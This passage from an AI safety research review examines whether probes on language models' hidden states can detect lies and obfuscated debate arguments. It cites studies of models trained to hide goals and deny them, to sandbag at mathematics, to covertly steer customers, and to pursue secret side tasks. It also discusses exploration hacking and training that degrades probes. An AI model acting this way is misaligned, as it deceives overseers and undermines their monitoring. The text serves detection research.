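| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Output probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the lying models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies where the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave that method an advantage.

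Some of the drop comes from badly placed thresholds. Both probes still reached an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The first probe also did poorly when a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide the user's gender, so it may not suit this type of lie. But the "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training did weaken the signal this probe relies on.

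*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) provides similar evidence for deception that models were not instructed to produce. A detector separated truthful responses from instructed deception with an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.72 for uninstructed deception.

More training data seems to help probes a great deal. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In most of them, an assistant gives a true or false answer and then says, truthfully or not, whether it answered accurately. The probes could also read more of the model than usual. The most flexible, a small transformer, read six layers and every token in the final exchange.

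The team tested this probe on seven hidden-goal models from Cooney and colleagues and an eighth of their own. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of having a particular goal, which was true for one model and a lie for the other. Nobody could have identified the lie from the text, but the probe distinguished the two denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

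Here too, output probabilities revealed about as much as hidden states. Hollinsworth and colleagues followed each denial with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of the admitting and denying answers. This gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Training the models to deny their goals had not removed the information from their output probabilities.

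### Intent, falsity and wording

A probe that catches lies may be detecting an intention to mislead, a statement the model represents as false, or something else that goes with lying. *Interpretability*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists as an open question whether researchers can separate intent to deceive from truthfulness, validity and confidence inside a model.

Intent is hard even to define for these systems. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the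 disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it had only acquired a habit. A debater trained to persuade could also learn to write obfuscated arguments out of habit, without any intent for a detector to find.

The training texts for the first probe in the table break off five words before the end of each statement, so the labels record whether the model was instructed to deceive, not whether it said something false. The probe therefore seems to target intent, but probes of this type also respond to pretence. In *Position* (2026), they often fired on sarcasm, and on models reciting an actor's lines or translating a deceptive sentence. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the problem of intent by targeting only statements that the model believes are false, so their definition leaves out true statements meant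 to mislead.

Probes can also detect the words that liars use instead of the lying itself. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial reaches an AUROC of 0.92 without access to the model. The researchers averaged hidden states separately for role-play with deceptive and honest characters, and took the difference as a direction for lying. This direction mostly tracked the wording, and it did no better than random directions on 190 replies that all read "I do not know the answer", 78 of which were lies.

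They then built a direction for knowledge by placing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could, and taking the difference between the average hidden states. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in a fourth. But the lies and honest denials followed different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, none of six detectors caught half of the lies in any model, even where they ranked lies well.

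Prompting a model to argue the false side of a debate is much like prompting it to play a character, so research on role-play is relevant to debate. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier probes, using 8,916 answers from models responding as themselves or as characters such as a flat-earther. Many of the probes failed to recognise the characters' falsehoods, and all eight failed at least one of three further tests, in which the true answer was unlikely, contradicted a character's belief or broke a formatting instruction.

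These failures do not mean the model adopts the character's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes to score statements that historical figures would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light. On its scale, 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as a historical figure raised the scores of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, and prompting also had little effect. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. Training that made the model broadly malicious added 0.28 to the scores of a group of falsehoods that included denials of historical atrocities. The researchers supplied these statements, so the model had not chosen to assert them.

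A debater prompted to argue the false side therefore probably still represents its conclusion as false, but training can weaken that representation. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave with equal hostility. A probe for deceptive intent flagged the "liar" but scored the "fanatic" close to an honest model.

The signal can also depend on when researchers look for it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers. The model behaved normally with free users, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials when they asked about the same goal. The model may not have represented itself as having the goal in those conversations. If so, researchers should read a builder's hidden states while it argues, because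 a separate interview could miss what it represented at the time.

### From a false sentence to a flawed argument

In an obfuscated argument built with Barnes's recipe, the conclusion is a lie but the steps are not, because the builder thinks each one is probably right. A perfect detector of knowing falsehoods should therefore flag the conclusion but not the wrong step. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. A perfect detector of intent would not single out the wrong step either. The builder writes every step with the same purpose, so the detector should flag them all.

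A model that plants a flaw knowingly states something false at a particular step, so a lie probe might locate the flaw. The nearest evidence comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who gave AI agents an ordinary computing task and, in some runs, a secret side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared a probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". They counted every step from the start of the side task onwards as positive, and the earlier steps and all steps of the honest runs as negative. The best probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another.

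So a probe can show roughly when a model starts doing something it knows it should not. The location is coarse because every later step counted as positive, whether or not it served the side task. The deviation was also visible in the text, since language models that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. An obfuscated argument would give such readers much less evidence of its flaw.

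If a model decides in advance where to plant a flaw in its argument, its hidden states might reveal that decision before it writes the flawed step. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that an agent's hidden states before a decision can predict whether it will deceive. The paper's labels record what the agent did, so the hidden states predict behaviour without directly showing that the agent had a plan.

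Proofs of false theorems would be a better test case, because any complete one must contain an error. *BrokenMath* (2025) is a benchmark for sycophancy in theorem proving, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. But no published study seems to have examined a model's internals while it writes a proof of a false theorem. Researchers would first have to ask the model separately whether the theorem is true, because the faulty proof is an honest mistake if the model can't tell that the theorem is false. If it can, they would still need to find out whether it can recognize where the error is.

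### What a direct test would need

The first obstacle is a lack of arguments to test. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments, but no such dataset appears to exist yet. To test whether a model internally represents where a flaw is, researchers would also have to know the location of each flaw, even though the model that built the argument must not know it.

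*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into each of several correct solutions, then checked by hand that it was the only error. The researchers therefore knew where each error was, but a careful reader could also find it. Researchers could use arguments like these to confirm that a probe works on findable flaws before trying it on hidden ones.

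The factoring argument offers a way to hide a flaw from the builder but not from the researchers. If they choose the primes and *X* themselves, they know which of the argument's two claims about the factors of *N* is false. They can then vary what they tell the model beforehand:

| Argument | *N* | What the model learns beforehand | Expected location signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw the builder can locate | Composite | The two primes | Yes |
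| Unlocated flaw | Composite | Only that *N* is composite | None once *N* is too hard to factor |
| Honest argument | Prime | That *N* is prime | No flaw to locate |

The two flawed arguments can be identical word for word, and the honest argument differs only in its numbers. Researchers could lengthen all three equally by dividing the range of possible factors into more intervals. Jayabahu notes that when a prompt states the answer, a probe may simply read a stored copy of it. Giving the model the primes, instead of telling it which claim is false, also avoids this problem.

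With two claims, *X* has to be set so that each is equally likely to be false. Otherwise, always picking the claim more likely to be false would beat guessing without using the model at all. In a test on 400 arguments, a probe that only guessed would score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. If the numbers are very large and the flaws have not been located, a higher score would most likely mean that the labels had leaked into the text.

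The most informative results would come from numbers of intermediate size. Researchers could start with numbers that the model can factor and increase their size, each time asking the model which claim is false and giving it time to reason. At some size, its answers would be no better than chance. If a probe could still identify the false claim at that size, the hidden states would contain information about the flaw that the model could not report. If the probe failed at the same size or earlier, the experiment would provide no evidence of such information.

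This would not show what happens in less tidy arguments. The counting debates of Barnes and colleagues could be a second test. A program can count the primes in every interval exactly, while the builder has only rough estimates, so researchers would know how far off each claim was.

In every version, the probe has to beat the builder's own answers and output probabilities. It also has to beat a classifier that sees only the text, and a probe on a second model that reads the argument but did not write it or receive the private information.

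Researchers should also use one fixed probe for all the arguments they compare. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of the instructions to a model that was meant to lie to rivals. The AUROC for the truth ranged from 0.08 to 1.00 with a new probe fitted to each wording, but only from 0.875 to 1.00 with one fixed probe on the same data. If researchers fitted one probe to planted flaws and another to unlocated ones, a difference between the two probes' scores could come from the fitting alone.

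## How far can probes detect obfuscated arguments?

Probes could probably detect some obfuscated arguments, mainly by reading whether the model that built the argument represents the conclusion as false. They would also flag many honest arguments and would rarely show a supervisor which step to check. We can only infer their accuracy on obfuscated arguments from related experiments.

### Belief, intent and the wrong step

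A probe could look for the builder's belief that the conclusion is false, for an intention to mislead, or for the wrong step itself.

| Detector | What the builder must have computed | Labels that don't require checking the argument | Planted flaw | Unlocated flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | That the conclusion is false | Questions with known answers | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | A plan to mislead the judge | Instructions to be honest or to deceive | Yes, if the builder means to mislead | Yes, if the builder means to mislead |
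| Step | Which step is wrong | Errors that researchers inserted or generated | Yes | Only if locating the flaw is feasible |

The belief detector works for both kinds of flaw because it does not use the argument's individual steps. It fails if the model that built the argument represents the conclusion as true, and it may fail if the model learned to persuade without working out the answer.

Its labels are also relatively easy to obtain, since researchers can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails, as Barnes did in the two-pipes case. Researchers could collect arguments like that one, label each by whether its conclusion is true, and train a probe on them.

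They would also need evidence that the model itself knows the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes a fact if, for example, it predicts a body of training text well and could not have done so without learning that fact. In other cases the conversation provides enough evidence, such as when a prompt tells the model that *N* is composite and the model then argues that *N* is prime.

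However, a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Researchers who want a builder to argue against its own belief should therefore ask it to defend the wrong answer without telling it that the answer is right.

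An intent detector works only if the model building the argument writes it because of how it will affect the judge's beliefs. Researchers can label examples without checking any arguments by instructing a model to be honest in some conversations and deceptive in others. But a model that follows such an instruction may only be playing a role, and a model that misleads people without being told to may do so out of habit.

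Smith and colleagues compare these possibilities to animal behaviour. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Researchers can try to distinguish the last two by checking whether the behaviour changes when the target is clearly sceptical. For example, they could tell a builder that the judge is an expert on Bernoulli's principle. If the builder still makes the same argument, the obfuscation may be a habit, and there may be no intent for a detector to find.

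A step detector is likely to work only on planted flaws, since no probe can reliably find a flaw that is infeasible to locate. Its labels are also the hardest to obtain, because researchers have to insert the errors themselves or choose the primes in a factoring argument. A probe trained on inserted errors might recognise only similar ones.

### The case for reading the belief directly

Building a belief detector is part of a broader problem, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces with the example of an AI system guarding a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. For some sequences, the footage looks good only because the actions tamper with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the system must represent the tampering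 somewhere.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, a component that uses the system's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. Similarly, a supervisor who learned that a builder represents its conclusion as false could reject the argument without finding the flaw.

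This approach would avoid a basic limit of debate, because a reporter would read the answer without needing a justification for it. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers, but they can support far fewer to that level with an argument a layperson can check in reasonable time. Obfuscation exploits this gap between knowing an answer and being able to justify it.

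The analogy with the diamond is imperfect because the system must represent the tampering to predict the camera footage, whereas a builder can write a persuasive argument without computing whether its conclusion is true.

Training a reporter is also difficult. The obvious method is to train it on questions that people can answer confidently, then hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters could do equally well in training. A *direct translator* reports what the model represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. Their answers agree whenever people are right, and when people make mistakes, the human simulator matches their labels better. If an obfuscated argument would convince the judge, the human simulator would report that its conclusion is true.

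One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers are more variable or depend more on the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that this can fail because the reporter can use the model's state as a source of random numbers and pick any possibility consistent with what people can see. If a judge would give certain arguments a 10% chance of being wrong, the reporter would call about one in ten of them wrong, chosen at random. Its answers would vary with the model's state but contain no information about which arguments are wrong.

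Researchers who know answers that the judge doesn't can partly avoid the problem by training on arguments that fooled the judge. A reporter that simulated the judge would get those wrong, though one that simulated the researchers would not. Such examples can help a lot. In the game with allies and rivals, Jayabahu's probe, trained on conversations with both, worked even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer every rival falsely. But Jayabahu always knew the secret bit, and supervisors will most need a reporter on questions that nobody can answer.

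A model that learned to persuade judges probably represents what the judge will believe. A small probe could not simulate a person from scratch, but it could use this representation. It might then detect whether an argument is convincing instead of whether its conclusion is true.

### Training without answers to the hard questions

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for cases where people cannot label the questions they care about. For one method, they trained a probe on easy questions, using statements about which of two numbers is larger. For another, they used no labels and looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates contradictory statements. They tried these and several prompting methods on two Llama 3.1 models, using tasks whose answers they knew.

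Many of the methods detected something more prominent than truth. One task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods. Another task was to classify political comments as factually correct or incorrect. All but one family of probes gave answers that matched the comments' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

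The methods also had trouble when malicious examples were rare or absent in the training data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could detect malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. The probe trained on number comparisons, which did not use this data, reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. That is encouraging for training on easy questions, but the probe scored only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. No other method exceeded 0.75 with either model. If obfuscated arguments are rare, unlabelled collections of arguments will be just as lopsided as this training data.

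The methods also gave confident scores to claims that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements. The value judgements should have received intermediate scores. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics; 50% would mean that scores varied equally on both kinds of claim. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Barnes's recipe uses claims that the builder cannot judge, so a probe might give confident but meaningless scores to many of its steps.

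Combining the methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people will use these methods where they have no known answers to check the scores against. Probes may also not be the best way to detect lies. In tests by Anthropic, truth probes did worse at this than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose 1% of the arguments a supervisor receives are obfuscated, and a probe flags 80% of these and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 arguments, the probe flags 80 of the 100 obfuscated ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. So only 80 of the 575 flagged arguments, or about 14%, are obfuscated. Of the 9,425 arguments it does not flag, 20 are obfuscated, or about 0.2%.

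For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the probe could flag at most eight of the 9,900 honest arguments. Even that catch rate is optimistic, given that the confidence probe of Subhnil and colleagues missed 81% of single-step failures in the larger of their two models.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common obfuscation is. If training led a builder to obfuscate 20% of its arguments, 80% of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

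Researchers often measure a probe's false alarms on text that is nothing like a long argument. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) sets the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, and still judges the probes insufficient as a robust defence. Such a threshold may produce many more false alarms on long honest arguments, because a model is often unsure about those as well as about obfuscated ones.

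If an honest builder is 99.9% sure of each of an argument's 1,000 steps and has no other evidence for the conclusion, it should be only 37% confident in the whole argument. A probe that responds to doubt might well flag such an argument. If the probe in the example flagged 30% of long honest arguments instead of 5%, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

A belief detector should do better when the builder has separate grounds for its answer. A physicist may be sure of a result because of energy conservation, even if the step-by-step argument for a layperson is long and fragile. The detector would then find that the builder is confident in the conclusion, whatever it thinks of the individual steps. But if the written argument is the builder's only reason for its answer, doubts about the steps will also make it less sure of the conclusion. This may be common in new research, where supervisors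 would most want help. To learn how serious the problem is, researchers would have to measure false alarms on long honest arguments about such questions.

### Acting on an alarm without a location

The simplest response to an alarm is to reject the conclusion. This does little harm if the supervisor can safely do nothing, for instance by not carrying out a risky plan. In the example, however, it means rejecting 495 honest arguments to stop 80 obfuscated ones. If the question has more than two possible answers, rejecting one also leaves the question unanswered.

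The supervisor could instead ask for an argument with independent support. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. Random checks work well on robust arguments. If an argument fails only when at least 10% of its steps are wrong, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of hitting a wrong step. If one wrong step in 1,000 is enough to ruin it, the same 30 checks have a 3% chance. But some honest builders will have no robust argument to offer, and Barnes and Christiano believe this is the case for many important decisions.

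An alarm can also help a supervisor decide which arguments to check. Suppose each of the 10,000 arguments has 1,000 steps, each obfuscated one has a single wrong step, and the supervisor can make 500,000 checks. If the supervisor spread the checks evenly, they would cover 50 steps per argument and find about five of the 100 flaws. If the supervisor checked only the 575 flagged arguments, the checks would cover about 870 steps of each and find about 70 flaws.

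These figures are based on the assumption that a checker will recognise the wrong step on seeing it. That may be reasonable for an argument that is merely long, but not for the factoring argument, because each of its steps covers a vast range of numbers.

Questioning the builder while probing it may also help, because a question directs the model to a specific claim and a probe may still work if the model lies convincingly in reply. For example, a supervisor could ask a builder whether *N* is prime and probe its hidden states as it answers. In 2025 The Alignment Project, an international research fund, listed combining probes with deliberate interrogation as a research question and said it knew of no earlier work on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since used this combination.

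### Why the alarm makes a poor reward

In ordinary debate, a debater who accuses the other side of a mistake has to lead the judge to a step that is visibly wrong. An alarm that doesn't locate the flaw can't be tested this way. Suppose a flagged argument has a 14% chance of being obfuscated, and the supervisor checks 100 of its 1,000 steps at random. If all 100 are right, the chance falls only to about 13%, because most partial checks would find nothing even if the alarm were correct.

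This is a serious problem if developers use the alarm as a training reward. If they penalised every flagged argument in the example, about 86% of the penalties would fall on honest ones. The builder could reduce its penalties by avoiding long or uncertain arguments, even on questions where an honest answer requires them. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) discusses how training against a probe can also make the probe less reliable.

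If alarms then became rarer, developers could not tell whether the builder had stopped obfuscating or the probe had stopped detecting it, even by checking a few steps. It would be safer to leave the alarm out of the reward and use it to choose which arguments people examine in detail.

### Would the debaters find a flaw if there were one?

Barnes hopes for a protocol for determining whether the debaters would know which branch of an argument contained a flaw, if it had one. Their failure to point to a flaw is good evidence that the argument is sound if they would know where the flaw was, but little evidence otherwise.

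Barnes and Christiano call an argument *scrutable* to a model if the model could locate a flaw in it. They expect an argument to be scrutable when its structure matches the concepts the model uses. Debate can fail because every argument that people can follow is inscrutable to the model, or because scrutable arguments exist but the model cannot convince the judge that they are scrutable. Evidence from the model's internals could help the judge in the second case.

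Barnes gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021) in which one debater offers a proof that a primality test works, and the other replies that the proof contains a mistake but is too long for them to find it. The second debater is making a claim about their own abilities, and a dishonest debater gains by understating those abilities.

A supervisor could test the reply by altering lemmas in copies of the proof and checking whether the model's hidden states indicate where the flaw is. For example, if the proof argues that *N* has no factor in any of a thousand intervals, researchers could move the false claim from one interval to another by choosing different prime factors for *N*. If the numbers were large enough, the hidden states should give no usable sign of which interval contained the false claim.

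The supervisor could also ask the debater which lemma had changed, so a probe would add information only if the debater noticed the change and pretended not to. The test would be more convincing if another copy of the model wrote the altered lemmas to be hard to notice.

Even a working protocol would not reveal everything a model knows. As Barnes acknowledges, models may know things for which there is no argument that people can understand. For example, a model that learns to translate a language without any translated texts may translate it well even if it cannot justify its translations step by step to someone who doesn't know the language.

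### Supporting debate with evidence from internals

Barnes told AXRP that debate would need "another piece" for people to learn everything a model knows, and described *imitative generalization* as a candidate. This method searches for an explicit set of rules and facts that people, with AI help, judge plausible and good at predicting the training data. A debater could appeal to those rules when defending an intuition, such as the sense that energy arguments work better than arguments about forces. Reading the model's belief directly from its hidden states, which imitative generalization does not do, is another way to use knowledge that the debaters cannot justify step by step.

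The alignment team at UK AISI wants to combine theorems about debate with evidence from models' behaviour and internals. It organises this work around a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For debate, a developer would have to support four claims:

- Training has taught the models to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well means giving correct answers.
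- The models behave similarly after deployment.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The theorems about prover-estimator debate support only the claim that good play produces correct answers. Evidence from models' internals is most relevant to whether training has taught them to play well. A model might engage in *exploration hacking*, deliberately avoiding certain strategies during training so that they are never reinforced. From the outside, it could look as though it had finished learning. UK AISI expects that ruling this out will probably require some understanding of the model's internals. It is unsure whether current interpretability methods will scale, and is also looking to mathematical theories of learning.

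Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes a related worry that a model may earn high reward while knowing of a counterargument, or of a similar input on which it would behave badly. Finding these cases efficiently seems to require search tools that can access the model's internals.

Even successful training would leave some errors. An error rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong answers in a million. Random errors might do limited damage, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could control which answers it gets wrong. A belief detector could help by flagging answers that the model represents as false, even when the arguments for them look good.

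Suppose debate let through 10% of false conclusions and a belief detector missed 20%. If their failures were independent, only 2% would get past both. But a model that learned to obfuscate by habit might defeat both for the same reason. It could win debates with arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, without ever representing its conclusion as false.
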